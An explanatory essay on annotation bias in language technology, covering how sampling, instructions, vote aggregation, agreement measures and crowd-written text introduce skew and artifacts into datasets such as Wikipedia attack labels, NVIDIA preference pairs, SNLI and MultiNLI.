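# Annotation bias in language technology: how labelling choices pass into trained models

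## How text data is labelled and when a label is biased

Annotation means attaching labels to text so that a computer program can learn to label new text in the same way. An email might be labelled "spam", a film review "positive", and a comment "toxic". A program that learns from such examples is called a classifier, and it usually returns each label with a score for how likely that label is. Chatbots depend on annotation too. Their developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred one. Annotators were once always people, but language models now do part of the work and are also called annotators.

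Annotation bias arises when some feature of the labelling process pushes many labels in the same direction. The feature may be a definition in the instructions, the screen layout, the choice of annotators, or the rule for combining several people's answers into one. A classifier cannot separate this bias from the task itself, because it learns only from the texts and their labels. It is hard to decide whether a given label is biased, because that depends on what the label should have been, which dataset makers often don't specify.

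### One comment, from sampling to testing

Suppose one Wikipedia editor writes to another on a discussion page, "You absolute muppet, you've reverted your own edit again." ("Muppet" is a mild British word for a fool.) Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a classifier for personal attacks on such pages, and their paper, *Ex Machina*, describes the work in enough detail for us to follow this comment through the process.

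Researchers building a dataset of personal attacks could afford labels for about 116,000 of the 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. They drew 37,611 at random, but annotators found attacks in only 0.9% of these, too few to train on. So the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Annotators found attacks in 16.9% of these. By these figures, about 39 of every 40 attacks in the finished dataset came from the sample of blocked users, and a comment was far more likely to be included if its writer had been blocked for personal attacks.

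Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of the question for annotators on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Below it were boxes for an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack, some other kind of attack, and no attack. The annotators came from Crowdflower, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had to score at least 70% on ten test questions, which removed roughly the worst 2%, and more test questions were mixed in with the real ones later. Because the researchers chose the test questions, the test screened out careless annotators and also, to some extent, people who read insults differently from the researchers.

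In the dataset used by Wulczyn and colleagues, at least ten annotators labelled each comment. Suppose six out of ten call a comment an attack and four do not. A majority vote records "attack" and discards the other four labels, which matters most when those four annotators have something in common. The alternative is to keep the fraction, 0.6, as the label. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers both ways, and the fractions worked better even for predicting the majority's label. Using fractions raised their best design's score from 95.9 to 96.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 means that every attack ranks above every harmless comment.

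Finally, the researchers randomly assigned three fifths of the labelled comments to training, one fifth to tuning and one fifth to testing. The same six annotators had labelled all three sets by answering the same question. If they misread a joke between friends, a classifier that flags such jokes is scored as correct.

Few datasets come with a complete record of how they were labelled. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which used human annotators. Of the papers with human annotation, 22% mentioned a pilot study and 18% mentioned training the annotators. Where several labels had to be combined into one, 34% of papers reported a majority vote and 46% did not clearly report any method. Some teams surely did more than they reported, but a reader trying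 to trace a skew to its source has only the written account.

### One preference pair, from two answers to a chatbot

Preference data goes through similar stages, except that annotators compare responses instead of assigning categories. Less information about it is public. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training chatbots from human feedback, that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The closest is a series of datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these, which has 40,476 pairs.

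Each pair starts from a prompt that NVIDIA's team took from public collections of real chatbot conversations. Two different models from a pool of 17 answer it. Three to five annotators then compare the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and write a sentence or two of justification. A seventh option declares both answers invalid, and one such vote removes the pair. From the remaining scores the team keeps the three that lie closest together, drops the pair if even those differ by more than two points, and rounds their average. Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The team keeps 2, 2 and 1, discards the scores of the two annotators who preferred the first answer, and records the pair as a 2, meaning that the second answer is better.

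Some of the annotators' habits may survive this filtering. The contractor Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and coding pairs, where scores cluster around −2 and 2. Another contractor, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual pairs, where scores cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer verdicts. They also point out that the multilingual prompts may be easier, so that the answers differ less. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

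The pairs then train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers usually throw away the strength of each preference and keep only which answer won, as Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, explains. The link between wins and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

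The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer is good, and one answer in a pair is still preferred when both are wrong.

In preference training, the last stage, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A leaning among annotators directly affects these scores. If annotators pick the friendlier of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the score gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Because the formula has no separate term for annotators' tastes, the reward model will add that bonus for friendliness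 even on prompts where nobody asked for it.

### Random error and label skew

Annotators make many mistakes that have nothing to do with their leanings, such as clicking the wrong box or losing focus when tired. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. (Whether annotators have stable preferences at all is a separate question.) Collecting more labels is a known remedy for such mistakes.

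The remedy works because independent mistakes point in different directions. Suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of mislabelling a harmless comment, whatever the others do. Now take a different sort of harmless comment, the friendly insult, and suppose that 70% of the people in the annotator pool read it as an attack. The chance that a majority vote gets each comment wrong goes as follows:

| Annotators voting | Independent mistakes (20% each) | Shared leaning (70% each) |
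|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% |
| 5 | 6% | 84% |
| 9 | 2% | 90% |

Label skew is error that pushes many labels the same way, so collecting more labels does not cancel it. If most annotators lean towards the same wrong label, adding annotators makes that label more certain to win a majority vote. If fewer than half share the leaning, it will eventually lose the vote as more annotators are added, but it still shifts an average. When ratings scatter by about one point around the right value, the average of a hundred ratings will typically be off by a tenth of a point. If everyone also rates half a point too high, the average stays half a point too high however many people rate.

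The two kinds of error affect classifiers much as they affect votes. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with a simulation in which the true label of every item was known. They generated 3,000 items, corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They then tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. When the corruption was random, the network did better against the true labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned the overuse. If the overuse was heavy, the network's score against the corrupted labels was too high, because those labels had the same overuse. The set-up is artificial, with a single input feature and five possible labels, but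 the mechanism requires only that the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, as they usually do.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Dataset makers seldom know the true labels, so they check whether annotators agree with one another. Raw percentages mislead, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that chance alone would produce:

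κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both label 20 of them "statement" and both label 50 "request", so observed agreement is 0.7. One annotator uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. By chance, they would both choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so expected agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

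Correcting for chance agreement has the largest effect when one label is rare, as it is in toxicity data. If 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports a small check in which two people looked for personal attacks in 100 comments. They agreed on 96, but kappa was 0.69, which implies that they would have agreed on about 87 by chance. A kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, but Klie and colleagues consider such boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation.

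A high kappa rules out a good deal of carelessness, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to mark every comment that contains an insulting noun as an attack. Two diligent people will agree about the muppet comment and about everything else, kappa will be 1, and every friendly insult in the dataset will be labelled "attack". James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Artstein and Poesio make the point with witnesses, who may share a prejudice and all be wrong. A high kappa also doesn't show which kind of error remains. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, when the link between the input and the true labels was weak, overuse of one label could inflate test scores even with kappa above 0.8, the value that many researchers treated as a guarantee.

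An agreement figure also depends on whether researchers compute it before or after filtering the data. The NVIDIA preference data has a kappa of 0.89, calculated with a weighting that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the removal of outlying scores and disputed pairs. The figure therefore measures agreement only in the data that remained.

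### Three standards for a label

A label is biased if it departs in a consistent direction from what it should have been. That standard could be any of three things, and the muppet comment shows how much they can differ.

Some labels depend on a fact, such as whether one editor meant to hurt another with a comment. The two editors know the answer, and if they are old friends and no hurt was intended, the label "attack" is an error. When such facts can be checked, the errors can be counted. TACRED is a dataset about relations between people and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of around 6.7%. According to Klie and colleagues, a later team inspected every item and found an error rate of 23.9%.

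A label can also be judged against a written rule. If a platform forbids users to call each other insulting names, whatever the tone, then "attack" is the correct label for such a comment even between friends, and an annotator who doesn't label it that way has made a mistake.

The last is the views of a stated population, for which the right label is a proportion that changes with the population. Perhaps two in ten regular British editors would call the comment an attack, while among American newcomers it might be six in ten. A dataset that gives six in ten as the view of British editors is skewed, even if every annotator answered honestly.

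Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset makers should decide before they start whether annotators will apply a set rule or give the opinions of a population. To show how much the choice matters, they had 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave its personal opinion, 0.15 in the group that had only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines. The short definition therefore did nothing to move annotators away from their own views. The high agreement under detailed guidelines is useful to a company that wants its policy applied, but for someone who wants to know what people find hateful, it means that the guidelines have replaced the annotators' opinions.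 Surveying opinion properly is expensive. One study that the paper cites collected toxicity labels from 641 people and could cover only 15 posts.

Many datasets fall between these standards. Wikipedia has a written policy on personal attacks, but the Crowdflower annotators were asked for their own reading. Wulczyn and colleagues concede that they knew little about these 4,053 annotators, whose idea of an attack may differ from the Wikipedia community's, and they ask "who defines the truth for the property in question?" The labels therefore record the opinions of a population that nobody has described. Preference data mixes all three standards in a single judgment. NVIDIA's annotators could look up facts online, had a rule to mark down answers in the wrong language, and otherwise relied on guidelines and their own taste. At the large AI companies, as Lambert observes, the instructions that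 buyers and contractors agree on normally stay inside the lab, so an outsider who finds that a commercial chatbot flatters its users often cannot tell whether the annotators followed their instructions.

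## Clues that annotators leave in text they write

For tasks that lack suitable existing text, researchers give annotators a label and ask them to write text that fits it. Even if every label is correct, the dataset can be skewed, because people who write hundreds of sentences this way tend to reuse a few tricks. This repetition creates annotation artifacts, which are patterns that come from how researchers collected the data and that let a classifier predict the label without doing the task.

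### How workers wrote the inference datasets

Natural language inference is the task of labelling how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. Researchers used the task to test language understanding because getting it right requires a grasp of word meanings, numbers and negation, and some common sense.

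Earlier hand-labelled datasets had a few thousand pairs at most, too few to train a neural network well. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, therefore hired about 2,500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and collected 570,152 pairs, known as the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and had to write three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same method for MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. MultiNLI takes its premises from ten kinds of English, including phone calls, travel guides and fiction, because captions describe only visible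 scenes. Its 387 workers averaged about a thousand hypotheses each.

The usual checks found few problems in SNLI. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed on 98% of these, and the majority label matched the one the writer intended on 91%. But these checks look at one pair at a time, and Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that nobody can find an artifact that way, because it is visible only across the whole dataset.

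### Three shortcuts in one set of sentences

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrate the most common shortcuts with a single SNLI premise. The table shows this premise next to the example every worker saw in the instructions.

| | Example in the instructions | Sentences in the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. | A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. |
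| Definitely true (entailment) | There are animals outdoors. | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Might be true (neutral) | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Definitely false (contradiction) | The pets are sitting on a couch. | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

For the entailment, the annotator replaced "a woman" and "two men" with "at least three people", since making a statement vaguer is a safe way to keep it true. The neutral sentence adds a purpose that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. The contradiction contains the word "not". All three sentences follow the instructions, and none takes long to write.

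To see which words give labels away across the whole dataset, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word w and label l:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ]

Here p(w, l) is the share of cases in which the word and the label occur together. The measure is 0 if the word is as common under that label as elsewhere, and it rises as the word concentrates there. Adding 100 to every count kept rare words from topping the list by chance. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Neutral hypotheses tended to contain adjectives and superlatives such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", and in MultiNLI the word "because". Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no" and "never", as well as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed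 dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler measure, the share of a word's uses that fall under one label. In a sample of SNLI set aside for tuning models, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, and 88% of these were in contradictions. The share would be about a third for a word that gave no clue to the label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction.

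Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so no single shortcut by annotators explains much of the data. Length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, counting punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the caption that served as the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

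### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much these clues reveal by training fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, on only the hypotheses and their labels. Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than one that always gives the most frequent label. That majority-class baseline scored 34.3% on SNLI, while fastText scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%, and it did almost as well (52.3%) on kinds of text that were missing from its training data.

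Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same test with a neural network on ten datasets built in different ways. The network beat the baseline by 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, the two datasets for which workers had written the hypotheses. In five others, people had only labelled existing pairs, and the gain was zero on three and five to seven points on two. The last three were automatic conversions of older datasets, with gains of 0, 4 and 21 points.

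These results fit the idea that the clues come from annotators writing text on request, but they are weak evidence for it because the ten datasets also differ in size, subject and number of labels. Poliak and colleagues found no general trend across construction methods. Some of the gains also have other causes. The dataset with the 21-point gain contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. The dataset with the four-point gain was made by automatic word replacement, which often broke the grammar, and the network could apparently use bad grammar as a sign that the hypothesis did not follow.

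Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much the leading models of the time gained from the clues. They called a test pair "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and "hard" otherwise. The best of three models, trained and tested on both sentences, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the easy and hard scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and that earlier results had overstated progress.

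Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a stricter test using phrases of up to three words that strongly predict a label. Easy pairs contain only phrases that predict the right label, and hard pairs contain only phrases that predict a wrong one. For example, one hard hypothesis mentions "a gentleman with no chest hair". It follows from its premise, although "no" usually signals a contradiction. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 2017 network and two later models that were first trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

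| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 97.2 | 58.9 | 92.7 | 54.4 |
| BERT | 98.2 | 71.2 | 95.2 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 98.9 | 75.8 | 96.5 | 81.4 |

All of these models are long out of date, and their scores are of interest mainly for what they reveal about the data.

Part of the gap may have a cause other than clues. Suppose a worker meant to write a contradiction, but most of the people who checked it called it neutral. The sentence is then worded like a contradiction but labelled "neutral", so a classifier given only the sentence will probably get it wrong, and the pair will count as hard. People also disagree about such pairs. The majority overruled the writer on 6.8% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked. If all such pairs in the test set were in the hard third, they would make up about a fifth of it.

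### Clues that identify the annotator

Some writing habits are particular to one annotator. They matter when a few people write most of a dataset, which is common because researchers prefer to keep hiring workers who have done well. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such habits in MultiNLI and in two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (on science) and CommonsenseQA (on everyday knowledge). They first trained BERT with and without the writer's ID added to each example.

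| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant. In MultiNLI, a worker's ID can't predict the label by itself, because each worker wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. The ID can only help a model interpret that worker's wording.

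A model in normal use isn't given the annotator's ID, so Geva and colleagues also tested whether BERT could recognise the writer from the text, by naming one of the five most productive annotators or answering "other". They measured this with an F1 score, which combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. A perfect score is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA annotators, and 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA annotator, who wrote 24% of the questions. On MultiNLI every score was below 0.5.

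A model may do worse on text from people who wrote none of its training examples. Datasets are usually split at random, as the Wikipedia comments were, so the same people supply the training and test examples. Geva and colleagues instead held out all the examples from five annotators at a time and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points in all five trials, though each trial had only about 45 to 130 test questions. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, but repeated runs of one trial varied about as much. On MultiNLI, it ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

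Accuracy may drop on held-out annotators' examples because the model hasn't learned their habits or because they write harder questions. To tell which, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing others to keep the total constant. If the examples were just hard, this should change little. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the drop came from not having learned the writer's habits. On MultiNLI it hardly moved, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from difficulty. MultiNLI has hundreds of writers and 400,000 examples, and at that scale personal quirks seem to matter much less than the tricks that most workers share. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples.

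### Patterns copied from the instructions

Workers who have never met may use the same tricks because they all read the same instructions. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the entailment example in the SNLI instructions changes "two dogs" to "animals outdoors", and that "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. The neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", much as the worker who wrote about the bamboo seller did. The resemblance suggests that the examples influenced workers, but nobody collected a version of SNLI without them for comparison.

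In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 other datasets, mostly of questions and answers. For each dataset, they identified by hand the most common word pattern in the examples that workers had seen, then counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of what workers wrote. Quoref is a dataset meant to test whether a program can track who or what each expression in a passage refers to. About 36% of its instruction examples began with "What is the name" or a close variant, as did about 59% of the questions that workers wrote.

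Annotators can share a pattern without getting it from the examples in their instructions. One of the 14 datasets asks how long events last, and 88% of its questions contain "how long", which is how most people would ask anyway. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which ten graduate students in language technology wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when there were examples and in 38% when there were none. For Quoref's "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. So examples cause some of the repetition, but much of the use of "how long" would occur without them. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the group was small and its members were not paid crowd workers.

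Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions that followed the pattern and tested them on questions of both kinds. The largest effect was on DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in text, where the pattern is "How many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". The model's F1 score (out of 100) was 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. A model trained on both kinds scored 78.9 on the questions without the pattern, so they weren't harder in themselves.

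Real training sets contain both questions with the pattern and questions without it, and the damage is smaller when models train on both. On six datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version of the language model T5 on all the data. The smaller version averaged 53 on test questions with the pattern and 48 on the others, while the larger one averaged 55 and 53. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models are less sensitive to such patterns. Their results for another model, BART, support this less clearly, since its gap after the same training was about five points at both sizes.

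### What a test on partial input can prove

A test that hides part of the input shows that clues exist. Many papers also infer that models trained on the full data use the clues and ignore the rest, which doesn't follow. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that a simple classifier, or a model without the premise, had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one original pair, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis says she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment.

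A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with all its clues, averaged 73% on the 300 rewritten pairs and 91% on the normal test set, so it was using the premise most of the time but not always. It was right on 90% of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% (21 of 50) of those that changed from neutral to entailment. This is probably because neutral hypotheses contain added details, and the model kept treating details as a sign of "neutral" even after the new premise had confirmed them.

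Gururangan and colleagues defined hard pairs as those their word-counting classifier got wrong. A model that used only the same clues would therefore have scored zero on those pairs, but the best model scored 72.7%. Their claim that models rely heavily on artifacts fairly explains why the models did so much better on easy pairs, but here too it would be wrong to conclude that the models had not learned the task at all.

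*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model reached 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. It concludes that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations rather than reasoning. But the 61.6% shows only how well a model could do using clues in the hypothesis. A model that reads both sentences might reach the same score while relying little on those clues, and checking this requires a further test, such as rewriting the premise.

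A model that succeeds on partial input may be reasoning rather than exploiting shallow cues. The multiple-choice version of the test hides the question and shows only the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might use a shallow trick and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question was probably about recycling and answer that. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 language models on this task and found strategies beyond shallow cues, including recalling facts and eliminating options. This is only moderate evidence, because written reasoning may not match how a model actually reached its answer. Still, a high score without the question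 is weaker evidence about a dataset when it comes from a capable model than when it comes from one that only counts words.

A dataset can still contain clues to its labels when a model that sees only part of each example fails to predict them. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that the two together determine the label but neither reveals anything alone. A model that sees only one sentence must guess, but one that sees both can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

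They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. With the last noun of the premise added, it scored 74.6% and solved 15% of the pairs that had counted as hard. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added noun was "camera". No person would see a contradiction between the two, but children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, and the training data contained similar pairs in which they did.

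### When language models write the hypotheses

Researchers now often have language models write such examples, because models are cheaper and faster than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this removes the clues. They gave the SNLI instructions, almost unchanged, to three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained a BERT classifier on each set of hypotheses, without the premises.

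The classifier scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and found the labels mostly sound. They agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for the human-written pairs. But GPT-4 was much more repetitive than the human writers. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, which amounts to over a fifth of its contradictions. Ten words were enough to predict the label more than 60% of the time for all three models, but barely helped on the human-written pairs.

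The models left many of the same clues that people do. A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses but only 72% on the workers' own. The models also copied from the instructions. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting and Poliak note that "sitting" and "couch", from the example about the pets, became signs of contradiction in Mistral's output.

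The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Three models, all given the same prompt, replaced a crowd of about 2,500 people. The workers could read an FAQ page that warned them not to reuse sentences, while the models wrote each set of hypotheses with no record of the earlier ones. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak studied their output without the filtering that many dataset makers apply.

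*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) suggests that the familiar clues are avoidable. It used two text generators to write new inference pairs from Wikipedia sentences, some in the style of MultiNLI and some meant to be free of clues. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the clue-free ones. A classifier trained only on MultiNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style pairs, 54.3% on MultiNLI itself and 41.9% on the clue-free pairs. However, that classifier learned only MultiNLI's clues, so it would not detect new clues, like GPT-4's swimming pools, if the generators had introduced any.

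A similar doubt applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two chat models that saw only the hypotheses had F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But a chat model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever it has no premise would also score below 33.3%, even if the hypotheses contained clues to the label. A stricter check would be to train a classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses, as Gururangan and Poliak did in 2018.

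## Guidelines, question wording and screen design

In most labelling projects, annotators classify existing text. They cannot leave clues in its wording, but their answers still depend on what the researchers ask and how the screen presents the question. To measure that influence, researchers give the same texts to groups of annotators with different instructions or screen layouts. A few have also trained a classifier on each group's labels.

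### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they all apply one written rule. In their hate speech experiment, the descriptive question was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and the prescriptive one was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"

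Descriptive labels work like a survey. Researchers can use them to compare the views of different groups, find the posts that people dispute, or estimate how many users would accept a moderation decision. They are a poor basis for enforcing a company's policy, because nobody asked the annotators about the policy. Prescriptive labels are better suited to enforcement, and they come with a written rule that outsiders can read and object to.

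In prescriptive labelling, annotators all apply the same rule, so if two of them give different answers, one has made a mistake or the rule has a gap, and the researchers can fix either. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, so if two of them differ, they may really disagree or one may have misclicked, and the labels alone don't show which. A low kappa is therefore a fault in prescriptive data but may be a finding in descriptive data. Taking a majority vote on descriptive labels discards the differences of opinion they were meant to record.

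Surveys of opinion need many people per text, but prescriptive labels are also hard to collect because the guidelines have to cover almost everything. The guidelines Facebook's moderators were using in 2021 were 300 pages long. Annotators still use their own judgment in cases the guidelines don't cover, and sometimes even in cases they do. For example, prompts that tell annotators about a tweet's dialect reduce racial skew in the labels but do not remove it.

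*HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, is an example of prescriptive annotation. Its creators hired three annotators for each language or country, wrote extensive guidelines and had everyone practise on 100 posts. Each person then labelled 20,000 tweets. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of them. However, most tweets in a random sample are clearly harmless, so raw agreement would have been high anyway.

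### What a definition changes

A short definition is the usual compromise between asking for opinions and writing full guidelines. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested one on German tweets about the refugee crisis. The researchers first labelled 469 tweets themselves and agreed poorly, scoring 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. They then ran an online survey in which 56 internet users each rated 20 tweets. They randomly assigned 25 of these people to see Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

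People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for people who did not (p = 0.01). They called fewer tweets hate speech, 32.6% against 40.3%, but the groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Agreement was very low in both groups, with alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 depending on the question, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

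Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly adjusted their own opinions to match the definition. Their main evidence is that those who saw it gave different answers to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in only 18 of 500 cases. But the definition was a list of what Twitter forbids, so someone who had just decided that a tweet fit the list may have said "ban it" for consistency, without changing their opinion.

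The definition had little effect on which tweets people thought were worst. The share of people who called a given tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. The definition also left the hard cases open. Ross and colleagues mention the claim that "the refugees will live off our money", a sweeping and perhaps unfair generalisation. A rule against attacking people for their origin doesn't settle whether the claim is an attack.

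The choice of definition matters more when definitions disagree about specific cases. For example, some researchers who count protests include labour strikes, and others exclude them. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using language models as annotators, so that they could label the same texts under every definition. They collected 25 published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules, since new wording alone may change a model's answer.

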